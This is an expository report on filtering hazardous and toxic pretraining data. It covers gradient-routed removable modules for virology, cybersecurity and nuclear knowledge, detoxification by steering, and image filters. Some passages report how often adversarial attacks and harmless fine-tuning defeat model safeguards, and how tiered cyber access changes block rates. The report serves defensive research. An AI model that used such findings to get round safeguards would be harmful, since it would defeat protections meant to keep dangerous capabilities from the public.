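Replacement makes up well for mistaken removals, because one sound paper on immunology can teach much the same as another. It can also restore useful facts from hazardous documents, such as how cells make proteins, when harmless documents contain them too. It cannot restore knowledge that appears only in the hazardous documents, or knowledge that is itself hazardous, since any text that taught it again would defeat the filter. Wei was most concerned about this last kind of loss. Replacement therefore answers his objection for general biology, but much less for advanced virology.

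The published evidence on replacing removed text is indirect, because O'Brien and colleagues released no two models that differ only in that respect. The closest comparison is between the models trained with the strong and weak filters, which differ only in the last stage of training. In that stage, the weak filter kept documents that matched a keyword but that the classifier had cleared, and the researchers added more such documents to replace the ones it removed. The model trained with the weak filter avoided nearly all of the small loss on MMLU that came with the strong filter.

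The additional biology did not clearly restore hazardous knowledge, since scores on the hazardous questions were slightly lower in one test format and slightly higher in the other. This is encouraging, but the comparison does not separate the effect of replacement from that of a lower removal rate, and MMLU covers far more than biology. A clean test would apply the same filter to three models: one trained without replacement text, one with ordinary web pages as the replacement, and one with text from the same field.

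### A separate model for vetted users

Under O'Brien's other proposal, most users would get a model with less scientific knowledge. A developer would pretrain a single model on filtered text and then make two versions. The general version would go straight to the usual post-training. The other would first continue pretraining on the removed documents and other sensitive material, and would be available only to people who had registered in advance, such as biologists. Having two versions avoids much of the trade-off if only a small number of scientists need the knowledge and most of the danger comes from the general public. O'Brien guessed that the general version would serve more than 99% of users.

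Anthropic objects that training separate filtered and unfiltered models would be prohibitively expensive for the largest systems. The objection is strong if each model needs a complete pretraining run, but weaker for O'Brien's plan, in which the two versions share most of the run. Rathi and Radford also expect that a developer could add dual-use text back fairly efficiently without restarting pretraining. If a filter removed 8% of the corpus, one pass over the removed text would take about 8% as much compute as the original run.

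Each version would still need its own post-training and safety tests, and the developer would still have to vet users and protect the full model's weights from theft. Knowledge added at the end of training may also be less useful to a scientist than knowledge the model has built on throughout, but nobody seems to have published a test of this on research tasks. Anthropic is studying removable modules partly because they could provide both versions from one training run.

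### Filtering far more than necessary

Replacement and separate models are meant to limit how much wanted capability is lost to a filter. A developer could also filter very aggressively and rely on a larger model to learn the wanted subjects from the remaining data. This might be the only option for a hazard that no classifier can identify well.

Suppose a filter with a very low threshold removes 99% of medical text and, unnecessarily, 40% of everything else. The model can still learn other subjects from 60% of the original text but has only 1% of the medical text to learn medicine from, so the filter harms medicine far more than the rest. If large models need less text to learn a subject, losing that 40% should matter less as models grow.

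Rathi and Radford tested this with loss masking on models of up to 521 million weights, varying the share of tokens that the filter masked. In large enough models, heavier filtering came closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. However, it also made the models worse on all text, including non-medical text.

A loss that looks small can be expensive to make up. Suppose, for illustration, that loss falls with training compute C as

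L = aC^(−0.05).

If a filter raises the loss on wanted text by 2%, the developer needs 1.02^(1/0.05) = 1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49 times the compute to restore the original loss. An increase of about 50% might be acceptable for a small model, but not for one that already takes months to train.

The experiment gives limited support to the claim that a bad classifier can make a good filter. Rathi and Radford lowered the threshold of their best classifier, which still ranked tokens well. A poor classifier might mistake an entire neighbouring subject for the hazard, and a larger model cannot relearn a subject missing from its corpus. The larger models also trained on more text, so the experiment does not show how much of the recovery came from size alone. It therefore does not settle Wei's concern about broad filters at the scale that matters to him.

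### Quality filters at large compute

Developers also use quality filters to discard text they think a model would learn little from. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that the benefit of these filters can disappear when compute is plentiful.

Mohri and colleagues judged a dataset D by the best model that anyone could train on it, whatever the expense:

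L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(A(D, M, N)).

A is the training procedure, M is the number of weights, N is the number of training steps and ℓ is the loss on test text. The researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion weights on these samples, often making many passes over the same one. They averaged the test loss over three cleaner collections, two of web pages and one of synthetic text.

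On the smallest sample they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these and similar rules | 13% |
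| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb without duplicates, further selected by a quality classifier | 2.1% |

For the smallest model, most filters were clearly better than no filter, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with at least 330 million weights, once trained for long enough, did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions. Larger models reached this point sooner.

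The researchers then shuffled the words of additional web pages and mixed in up to eight times as much of this junk text as there was in the original sample. It harmed the smallest model, but the 330-million-weight model eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except at the largest amount, where training had not run long enough to tell. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, and a large enough model can use that information. Strings of random letters, which contain no such information, did little harm to the larger models.

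A simple linear model offers an explanation. Suppose the training text consists of several unrelated tasks, and the model has to pass everything it learns through r channels. If the inputs of the tasks do not overlap, the best possible model has an excess error of

Σ σⱼ², summed over all j greater than r,

where the σⱼ measure how much each independent pattern in the data contributes, from the largest to the smallest. Imagine two wanted patterns with σ² of 5 and 1, and one junk pattern with σ² of 3. With two channels, the model fits the 5 and the 3 and loses the wanted pattern worth 1. Removing the junk frees a channel for it. With three channels the model can fit everything, so the junk no longer does any harm. Real language models are far more complicated, but the example shows why a filter might help a small model and be pointless for a large one.

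For a model with a billion weights, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes over the 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and estimated that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. The exact figure deserves little confidence because the extrapolation spans a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text and considers only one of the five filters.

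The result is compatible with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that filtering remains important as models grow. They compared repeated passes over filtered text with a single pass over the larger set, whereas Mohri and colleagues also repeated the unfiltered text and looked for the best result, however much compute it took.

None of this shows that hazard filters stop working at large scale. A quality filter is meant to improve a model, so it fails if the discarded text would have helped, whereas a hazard filter is meant to keep an ability out and discards text because a model could learn from it. Mohri and colleagues did not remove any subject or test whether a model could learn one without the relevant documents. They also studied only pretraining and mostly measured loss.

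If large models can benefit even from poor text, as their results suggest, then removing harmless documents by mistake will eventually hurt them, and a developer should not count on a hazard filter to improve general ability. The loss from a narrow filter should still be small because it removes much less text. The weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 5% of the documents in the last stage, while quality filters discard between half and 98% of the text.

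Large models might learn from garbled or badly translated fragments of hazardous text that a filter misses. The shuffled pages make this plausible, though nobody has tested it with a dangerous subject. If developers relax their quality filters, hazard classifiers will have to handle much more varied text. Nearly three quarters of the tokens in the Common Crawl sample failed the English filter, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their hazard classifier only on English.

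### When small models give the wrong answer

Pretraining is expensive, so developers often choose their data by training small models first. The results can be misleading even about whether a filter helps or harms an ability. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and one billion weights on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. They compared mixtures containing FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational web pages, with mixtures containing RefinedWeb, which is filtered less strictly.

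| Change in accuracy with FineWeb-Edu instead of RefinedWeb | 240 million weights | 1 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | +2.1 points | +2.5 points |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | +5.0 points | −4.4 points |

The stricter filter improved performance on science at both model sizes. It made the small model better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but made the large model worse. This reversal shrank but persisted after fine-tuning. Part of it may be noise, since models of this size often do little better than chance on such tasks, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. But a developer who had tested only the small model would have wrongly expected the filter to clearly improve the large model on this task.

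A hazard filter's side effects could change with model size in the same way. A broad biology filter would look harmless in a small model that cannot yet do scientific reasoning, because the model has no such ability to lose. The available evidence on loss is more reassuring. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter for medicine did about as much damage to biology in their largest model as in their smallest. But their largest model had only about a billion weights, too few to test the research abilities that Wei wanted to keep.

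## Isolating cybersecurity and nuclear knowledge in removable modules

A filter that keeps hacking knowledge out of a model also makes the model less useful to network defenders. Training a second version for vetted users, as O'Brien proposed for biology, would help, but each additional hazard would require more versions. Gradient routing is meant to produce all of these versions in a single training run. The model trains on the hazardous text, but the training procedure directs most of what it learns from that text into a small set of weights, called a module, which the developer can later delete or keep.

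### Attack and defence share the same text

An attacker and a defender both start by looking for a flaw in a program. The attacker then writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in, while the defender writes a patch. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the same model capabilities serve both.

The same documents can also help both defenders and attackers. Administrators read security advisories to learn what to update, and attackers can read them to learn what to look for. Comparing a program before and after a patch also shows where the flaw was. A biosecurity filter can search for rare terms such as "filovirus", but vulnerable code has few markers of this kind. A buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, may come from an ordinary copying routine that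 lacks a length check.

An early forum proposal, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, shows roughly how much a thorough cyber filter would remove. It lists known vulnerabilities and techniques for exploiting them, but also the protections that operating systems use against those techniques, antivirus methods, and fuzzers, which look for bugs by feeding a program unusual inputs. It also lists some ordinary network code as a more debatable item. A model trained without any of this would probably be a poor assistant for a security team.

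Such a filter might still leave much of a model's cyber skill in place, because ordinary programming also teaches it. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, for cyber tasks, and attributes any cyber skill to general improvement. In Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but it produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 (Quartz, 2026).

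Leaving out training on cyber tasks is different from removing security text from the corpus, so this was not a test of filtering. Still, it suggests that the ability to find flaws comes largely with general programming ability, in which case a filter would have little effect on it. Writing exploits may depend more on specialised training. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents the gap in exploits as deliberate, but part of the gap could also reflect slightly weaker general ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* places Opus 5 slightly below Fable 5 in general ability, and Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5.

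According to ITPro, Anthropic also experimented during the training of Opus 4.7 with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities more than its other abilities. The company did not disclose the method.

### How much direct evidence there is

There is very little evidence on how well filtering works for cybersecurity or nuclear knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. *Deep Ignorance* covered only biology. Anthropic's 2025 filter targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published result is one pooled score, which does not show how well the filter worked on nuclear topics.

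The only published figures on filtering out cybersecurity or nuclear physics seem to come from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models without research papers on these subjects, mainly as a comparison for their own method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The technology company AE Studio developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic. The figures measure how well a model predicts the text of such papers, not whether it can carry out tasks such as breaking into a computer.

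### Gradient routing, batch by batch

A training algorithm processes text in batches and normally uses each batch's gradient to update every weight. With gradient routing, the batch's label determines which weights that gradient may update.

Each layer of a standard language model contains a large block of artificial neurons that processes one token at a time. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks beside it, one for each hazardous subject. A module consists of the blocks for one subject across all the layers, and the core is the rest of the model. The output of the blocks in a layer is

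h_out = E₀(h_in) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

where E₀ is the core block, Eᵢ is the block for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Training on real text then works as follows.

1. For a batch of general text, the core makes the predictions and the algorithm updates the core. In one batch out of five, chosen at random, one of the modules is also on and also learns. This gets the core used to working both with and without modules.
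2. For a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module predict together. The algorithm always updates the module, but it updates the core only half of the time. The other modules are off and do not change.
3. For a batch without a label, which occurs in only one of the experiments, everything is on and the algorithm updates everything.
4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module by setting its mᵢ to 0, or by removing its weights from the file altogether.

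The one-half in the second step is a compromise. In Anthropic's simplified description, the general weights are frozen whenever the model trains on dual-use text. This isolates the subject best, but it also keeps those weights from learning anything in the text that could help with other subjects.

Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model needed to match the loss of the model being tested. If the unfiltered model trained for 10,000 steps and reached that loss at step 7,000, the ratio is 0.7. Ideally, the ratio is close to 1 for wanted subjects and close to 0 for removed ones. In a test on children's stories, the researchers raised the share of labelled batches that update the core from none to all. The ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories, but it also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose modules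 they had deleted.

Deleting a module leaves whatever the core learned from the labelled text, along with any knowledge of the subject it gained from general text. Knowledge gained from general text also remains after filtering.

The module seems to take up most of the knowledge in unlabelled hazardous text, even though the algorithm updates both the module and the core on that text. Researchers call this effect absorption. Suppose an unlabelled virology paper contains the word "capsid", the protein shell of a virus. If the module has already learned enough from labelled papers to give that word a probability of 0.9, the loss on it is only 0.11, and little error remains for the core to learn from. The module's neurons also tend to respond more strongly to such text, so they receive larger updates. The separation would therefore reinforce itself once labelled examples have started it. Roland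 and colleagues regard absorption as a candidate explanation that still needs direct investigation.

### Selective Gradient Masking and wrong labels

The best evidence for absorption comes from Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a variant from December 2025. It reserves a few of the model's existing neurons and attention heads (the components that let a token draw on earlier ones) instead of adding blocks. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, SGTM sets the gradients of all other weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change. Training on unlabelled text can update all the weights. Developers then delete the reserved weights.

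SGTM's developers first trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. In one run, 20% of it, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The share that leaked into the rest of the model was therefore

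965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

A filter that missed the same stories would have a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns from everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Even the largest of these models is tiny, so the trend may not continue, but if it did, it would resolve the concern that larger models learn more from what a filter misses.

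The developers then varied both kinds of labelling error. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did at most error rates. Its advantage was largest when the labels caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish text, and it had none when they caught all of it. The SGTM model's English was worse than the filtered model's across most of the range.

Spanish is easy to isolate in a removable module because almost every word identifies the language. Cybersecurity text has far fewer such markers, so more of its content might end up in the model's core.

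A second experiment used English Wikipedia, where the label errors arose naturally. A classifier had assigned each article one main topic, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain a lot of biology. The developers trained models with 254 million weights and compared SGTM with two filters. The narrow filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the broad one also removed those labelled as medicine, chemistry or the environment. The table gives the percentage of training compute that each method in effect wasted on a subject, compared with an unfiltered model, with negative numbers indicating a gain.

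| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Broad filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

Wasting 95% of compute is equivalent to a 20-fold slowdown, and wasting 99% to a 100-fold one, so SGTM removed clearly more biology knowledge than either filter. But it also damaged neighbouring subjects much more than the narrow filter did. The filtered models improved on culture and history because they used the compute saved by skipping biology to train on other articles. SGTM still trains on the biology text, so it doesn't get this benefit.

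The final scores do not show which method is more selective, because SGTM removed more biology knowledge but also did more damage to neighbouring subjects. When the developers compared checkpoints from different points in training that had equal loss on the neighbouring subjects, SGTM had lost more biology than either filter. They found a similar pattern when the forget domain was articles on the military and warfare, which is some evidence that the result is not specific to biology.

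### GRAM compared with separately filtered models

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on two million synthetic children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. They gave four topics, such as "Alien Encounters", a module each and treated the other 44 as general text. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and the others with just one of the four each. All the models had about 26 million weights.

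They also tried two methods that use less compute. The first uses LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a small set of add-on weights while the rest of the model stays frozen. They trained a filtered model and then one add-on per topic. The second, MaxEnt, is a form of unlearning that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible. The table gives compute ratios averaged over the configurations.

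| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM performs almost identically to filtering here. The removed topics still have a ratio of nearly 0.8 with either method, because a story about aliens mostly uses the same words and plots as any other story. For example, in one prompt a character wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the model has him find a small glowing alien in the yard, while with the module deleted, he sees tiny robots working in the fields.

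### Results for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and other subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, program code and scientific papers. Four subjects each had their own module. One was Lisp, a relatively rare programming language, which stood in for the specialised code a company might want to keep private.

| Subject | Source of the labelled text, 40 million tokens each | Words that became harder to predict in a sample sentence |
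| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology | Biomedical papers from Europe PMC | latency, expression, viral |
| Cybersecurity | Papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems | attack, misclassify, instances |
| Nuclear physics | Papers from arXiv and a US Department of Energy archive | fission, scission, PES |
| Specialised code | Lisp programs from a public code collection | no sample |

Averaged over the four subjects, GRAM came close to filtering in both what it kept and what it removed. In each subject, switching the module back on restored roughly the unfiltered model's performance, with a ratio of 0.98 for virology. Deleting a module made the technical words in the third column much harder to predict but hardly affected the prediction of ordinary words. The separately filtered models had the same difficulty with the technical words.

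Filtering thus has a measurable effect on text about cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and both removed relatively more knowledge as the models grew. This trend is evidence about hazards outside biology because virology was kept, although their summary post names it as the forgotten subject. However, the trend is an average, so it could hide a weak result for cybersecurity behind stronger ones for nuclear physics and Lisp.

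The effect is modest. In a check with a model of 200 million weights, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.69 on the removed subjects. This is about a 1.4-fold compute slowdown (1 / 0.69), whereas Rathi and Radford reported a 7,000-fold slowdown for medicine in their largest model.

Differences in design probably explain most of this gap. Roland and colleagues averaged the loss over every token in a paper, including the many ordinary words that any model can predict, while Rathi and Radford tried to count only medical tokens. The models also differ in size.

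The labelling method may matter even more. Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source, so the cybersecurity filter left out a set of research papers but did not search web pages for the same subject. If only 0.3% of the 13.4 billion web tokens concerned security, that would be about 40 million tokens, as many as in the labelled papers. A model could learn still more about security from the code collection. A classifier that searched the whole corpus would presumably have a stronger effect, but it would also have to handle the overlap between attack and defence, which this design avoided.

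The choice of papers makes the cybersecurity result hard to apply to hacking. Much of the research on networks, operating systems and cryptography has nothing to do with breaking into computers. Even the sample sentence is about attacks that make a machine-learning model misclassify its input. The nuclear papers have a similar limitation. Their sample sentence describes how the energy of a nucleus changes on the way to fission, which is basic physics with little bearing on building a weapon. However, nuclear physics has a more distinctive vocabulary than cybersecurity, so it should be an easier subject for a classifier.

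### When half the labels are missing

A developer will rarely have a correct label for every document. To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues discarded half the labels and trained models with 400 million weights. The filter and the LoRA method treated unlabelled text as harmless, while GRAM trained on it with every module switched on.

GRAM then removed much more knowledge than filtering did. Its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. It did slightly worse on general text, where its ratio was 0.96 and theirs was 0.99. For this test, the researchers had to shrink each module to about an eighth of its usual size relative to the core.

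This agrees with the SGTM results and is the best argument for gradient routing over filtering. But the filter in this comparison was weak. A developer with labels for half of a corpus would normally train a classifier on them and apply it to the other half, which would catch much of what this filter let through. Rathi and Radford found that even imperfect classifiers can make effective filters if the developer is willing to lose more of the other text.

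The missing labels were also spread evenly. If they were concentrated in one kind of document, such as exploits written as ordinary code with no comments, absorption might fail because the module would have few labelled examples to start from. Roland and colleagues list errors that depend on the data's content as a question for future work.

### Sixteen configurations from one run

A developer can configure a model with four modules in 2⁴ = 16 ways, since each module can be on or off. The developer could give the general public the version with all modules off, a vaccine laboratory the version with virology on, and a power company's security team the version with cybersecurity on. An institute that protects the computers of nuclear plants could get the version with both cybersecurity and nuclear physics on.

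GRAM produces every combination of its four modules from one pretraining run. Filtering would need 16 runs to do the same, and each further module would double that number. The researchers' main comparison used five configurations, so filtering took five times as much training compute. Because the modules add weights, they trained GRAM on slightly less text to keep its compute equal to that of an ordinary run. Each module had 49 million weights, so all four made the model about a quarter larger. A version with one module on needs only a little more computation per token than the ordinary model.

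The number 16 is correct only if the modules work together, but when every batch had a label, training never switched on more than one at a time. Roland and colleagues tested this by switching on all four. Performance on virology stayed the same as with the virology module alone, whereas combining all four LoRA add-ons worsened performance on every subject. This difference and the result with half the labels missing are GRAM's main advantages over LoRA, which otherwise did about as well on the real text. The researchers do not yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

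Vetted users also need the full version to be good at the subject, and strong isolation can make it worse. In SGTM's default form, the model wasted 85% of its compute on biology even before deletion, so it would have been of little use to a biologist. A looser variant reduced this to 30%, but deletion then removed less. GRAM avoids most of this problem by training the core on some of the labelled batches and by showing the model the labelled papers three or four times as often as their share of the corpus implies.

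### Modules and the access controls in use today

Anthropic currently limits access to cyber capabilities with safeguards and leaves all of the model's knowledge in place. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 receives restricted questions on cybersecurity or biology, the system passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Despite the headline, Fable 5 has cyber capabilities, and the safeguards block their use.

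Verified security professionals can apply to have Claude block fewer of their cybersecurity requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access. The first covers defensive work such as malware analysis, the second adds authorised simulated attacks, and the third is for organisations that test high-risk systems such as power grids. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For a user without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With first-tier access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With second-tier access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

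Deleting a module would give firmer protection than these blocks, because a jailbreak cannot restore deleted weights. It could also protect an open-weight model if the developer deleted the module before release. But modules separate knowledge by subject, not by purpose as Anthropic's tiers do. A malware analyst and a penetration tester would both need the cybersecurity module, and an attacker could use it equally well once it is on. Splitting it into attack and defence modules would require labels that distinguish the two, but much of the text belongs to both. Modules would therefore be most useful for keeping a subject from people who don't need it, and a company would still have to monitor those who do.

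Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. Using it would considerably complicate the training of a large model, and nobody has tested it at that scale. Roland and colleagues also stopped after pretraining, so they do not know how the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant would affect the modules. That training might preserve the separation or teach the core some of the knowledge meant for the modules.

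## Filtering for toxic text, explicit images and stories of misaligned AI

Most of the filters described so far target knowledge. Developers also remove text and images they fear a model will imitate, for example by insulting people or drawing pornography. Such behaviour may be harder to filter out, because it requires no specialist knowledge and a model may need to see some examples to learn to avoid it.

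### Toxic text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that pretraining corpora contained a non-negligible amount of abusive text, and that language models sometimes produced toxic language even without a prompt. Filtering makes a raw model less toxic, as it did in Coalson and colleagues' experiment. But most people use models that have had further training, so it matters more how toxic the model is after the developer has also tried to detoxify it.

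In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the open model Olmo-1B with different amounts of toxic text. One version trained on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The others trained on the same pages plus posts from 4chan, a lightly moderated forum full of abuse, which made up between 5% and 25% of the corpus. Every version had the same amount of clean text, so a shortage of it cannot explain the differences between them. They ran the training twice for each mixture.

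The researchers then tried several ways of detoxifying the models. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful language. For activation steering, they trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell toxic from harmless text and picked the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model generated text, they shifted the activity of those heads away from the toxic direction. They also tried fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

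The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100, assigned by an automated service, on two sets of prompts. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text.

| Detoxification | Toxigen: clean data | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean data | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean data | Loss: 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
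| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without detoxification, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With any of these methods, it was less toxic. Strong steering gave the lowest scores but raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61. Weak steering is more useful because it brought that model's Toxigen score to 16.3 with almost no increase in loss, while the clean model still scored 19.8 after strong steering. Under steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data was 4chan text, and it rose again at higher proportions.

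Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents concepts. It has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.5 with the direction for anatomy. Moving the model's activity one unit away from toxicity then also moves it half a unit along the anatomy direction, and the model gets worse at writing about anatomy. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, patterns that were rare in training were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as they became more common. A model that has read very little toxic text may likewise have no clean direction for toxicity.

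The evidence for this in Olmo-1B is indirect. With 25% 4chan text, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average. This gain is small, but more heads also had very accurate probes, and steering uses only the heads with the best probes.

The experiment supports leaving some toxic text in the corpus if the developer controls how people use the model. The case is weaker for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can switch off the steering and get a more toxic model than filtering would have produced. Steering also gave limited protection against adversarial prompts. Attacks on the strongly steered models succeeded 46% of the time after clean pretraining and 38.5% of the time with 10% 4chan text, but the test used only 200 prompts, so chance could explain the gap. Loss masking, which Wang and colleagues used on toxic posts, may be a useful compromise.

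### Separating filtering from rewriting

*Safety Pretraining* reports a fall in successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, but filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored web text from 0 (harmless) to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores, and trained models with 1.7 billion weights. They trained one model only on text that scored 0. For the others, a language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 to explain the subject and its dangers. For example, a page showing postcards of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then essays on why such requests are wrong.

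All the models had the same instruction training, which included safety examples, and afterwards they nearly always refused harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to make models refuse less often, to test how robust the safety training was. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

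| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
| --- | --- |
| Original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, with rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral essays | 20.0% |

The rest of the improvement, to about 8%, came from tagging unsafe text during pretraining and then avoiding any continuation after which the model expected a tag. Filtering alone raised the rate by five percentage points, so the additions account for the whole improvement. The researchers added them one after another, so the table does not show how much each would achieve on its own.

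*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same model size, also found filtering alone to be the weakest option. Its models trained on harmless text first, with the rewritten text and refusals introduced at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the raw model that never got them was the least safe and those that got them after 20% or 60% were the safest, so more safety text is not always better. The comparison included no model trained on the original text, so it shows that rewriting improves on filtering, but not that filtering is worse than doing nothing.

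The same experiment suggests that the filter removed knowledge. The model trained only on harmless text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with rewritten text from the start. It was also more likely to continue a harmful prompt. This would be a failure for a chat assistant, but not necessarily for a weapons filter, because a model that complies with a request but produces nonsense is little use to an attacker. Filtering also doesn't always weaken refusals. Removing medical tokens made it easier to train Rathi and Radford's model to refuse medical questions.

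### Explicit images and their side effects

One might expect filtering to work better on image models, because drawing a particular kind of picture is more an ability than a tendency. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes an early attempt from 2022. OpenAI trained one classifier for violent images and another for sexual images, starting each with a few hundred examples and then having people label more of the images it was likely to get wrong. OpenAI set the thresholds to miss as few violent or sexual images as possible, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

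OpenAI tested the filters by training one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generated less explicit material. When prompted for a chief executive, the unfiltered copy generated more men than women, but the filtered copy generated almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

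To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in the loss. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets to guess which dataset an image x came from, and set the weight to

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Cats make up two thirds of what is left. A dog picture comes from the unfiltered set with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, so its weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives cats a weight of 0.75. Each dog picture then counts twice as much as each cat picture, which restores the balance. The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. If it learned exactly what the filter removes, it would give every remaining image the same weight, and the imbalance would remain.

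Reweighting brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" to within about 1% of their original values. Reweighting is an easy way to correct for a filter that removes too much of one group, but it cannot restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful images, partly to reduce the bias against images of women.

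Similar problems affect public datasets. *Who’s in and who’s out?* (2024) examined DataComp, a collection of captioned web images. Its quality filter removed data on some marginalised groups at higher rates, although these groups were already underrepresented. Its filter for explicit images failed to remove sexually explicit content.

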